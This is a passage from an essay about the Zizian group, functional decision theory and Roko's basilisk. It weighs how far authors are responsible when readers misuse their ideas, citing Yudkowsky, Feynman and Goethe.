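After the deaths of Lind and Maland in January 2025, the discussion became much more public. People who each knew part of the group's history could now compare what they knew, but the group also became famous, and accusations spread long before any trial. Some of the discussion was about the community's own beliefs. Anna Salamon, the director of CFAR, told The New York Times that year that many people believed AI would bring either utopia or everyone's death. She thought this was already partway to the dynamics of a doomsday cult.

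The newspaper also quoted a passage from LaSota's blog saying she had come to believe that if she kept trying to save the world, a coalition of unfriendly AIs would torture her until the end of the universe. Excluding someone with such a fear and warning others about them may protect other people, but it does nothing to relieve the fear.

### How responsible is the author?

Mojave calls functional decision theory the theoretical basis of the Zizians' conduct, although Yudkowsky and Soares wrote about blackmailers and predictors and did not tell anyone to fight the police. Yudkowsky felt that his ideas had been similarly misused in the case of the basilisk. He compared himself to a character who complains that his father only wanted to make a toaster and that others perverted the work into horrible machines.

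One argument for excusing the author is that readers make their own choices. Most people who read about FDT hurt nobody, and someone who ignores a theory's conditions has added a mistake of her own. It is also unclear how much the theory contributed to the violence, if it did. If authors had to answer for every misreading, few would publish anything difficult. And if misuse were enough to discredit a theory, its opponents could misuse it deliberately for that purpose.

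However, authors share some responsibility for how readers use their ideas. They know the conditions under which their arguments hold better than most readers do, and can often prevent a misreading with a few sentences. They also gain influence when people take their work seriously. Their responsibility is greatest when they could have foreseen the misreading. A writer who urges people never to surrender to anyone is more responsible for the resulting harm than one who analyses the case of a blackmailer with stated powers of prediction.

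Roko is harder to excuse on this view, because he thought his argument might expose its readers to punishment and published it anyway. Yudkowsky complained that Roko, given what he believed, had broken an obvious rule. The complaint holds even if the basilisk is harmless, just as pressing a button in the belief that it will hurt strangers is reckless even if the button isn't connected to anything. Roko could answer that he wanted to stop people from building a dangerous AI and had to describe the danger to warn them. But he could have written privately to the few people working on the design.

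An author's responsibility can grow after publication, once they learn how people are using the work. Bostrom gives the example of the physicist Richard Feynman, who joined the Manhattan Project for fear that Hitler would get an atomic bomb first. Feynman later thought he had been right to join, but wrong not to reconsider once it was clear that Germany could be defeated without the bomb. When Goethe published *The Sorrows of Young Werther* in 1774, he could hardly have foreseen that readers might imitate Werther's suicide, but the following year he added lines to a new edition in which Werther tells the reader not to follow him.

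Defenders of functional decision theory could state, wherever they introduce the theory, that it gives no reason to resist a lawful arrest. They could do this without accepting blame for anyone's death, just as a drug company can add a warning to a label without admitting that the old label was negligent.
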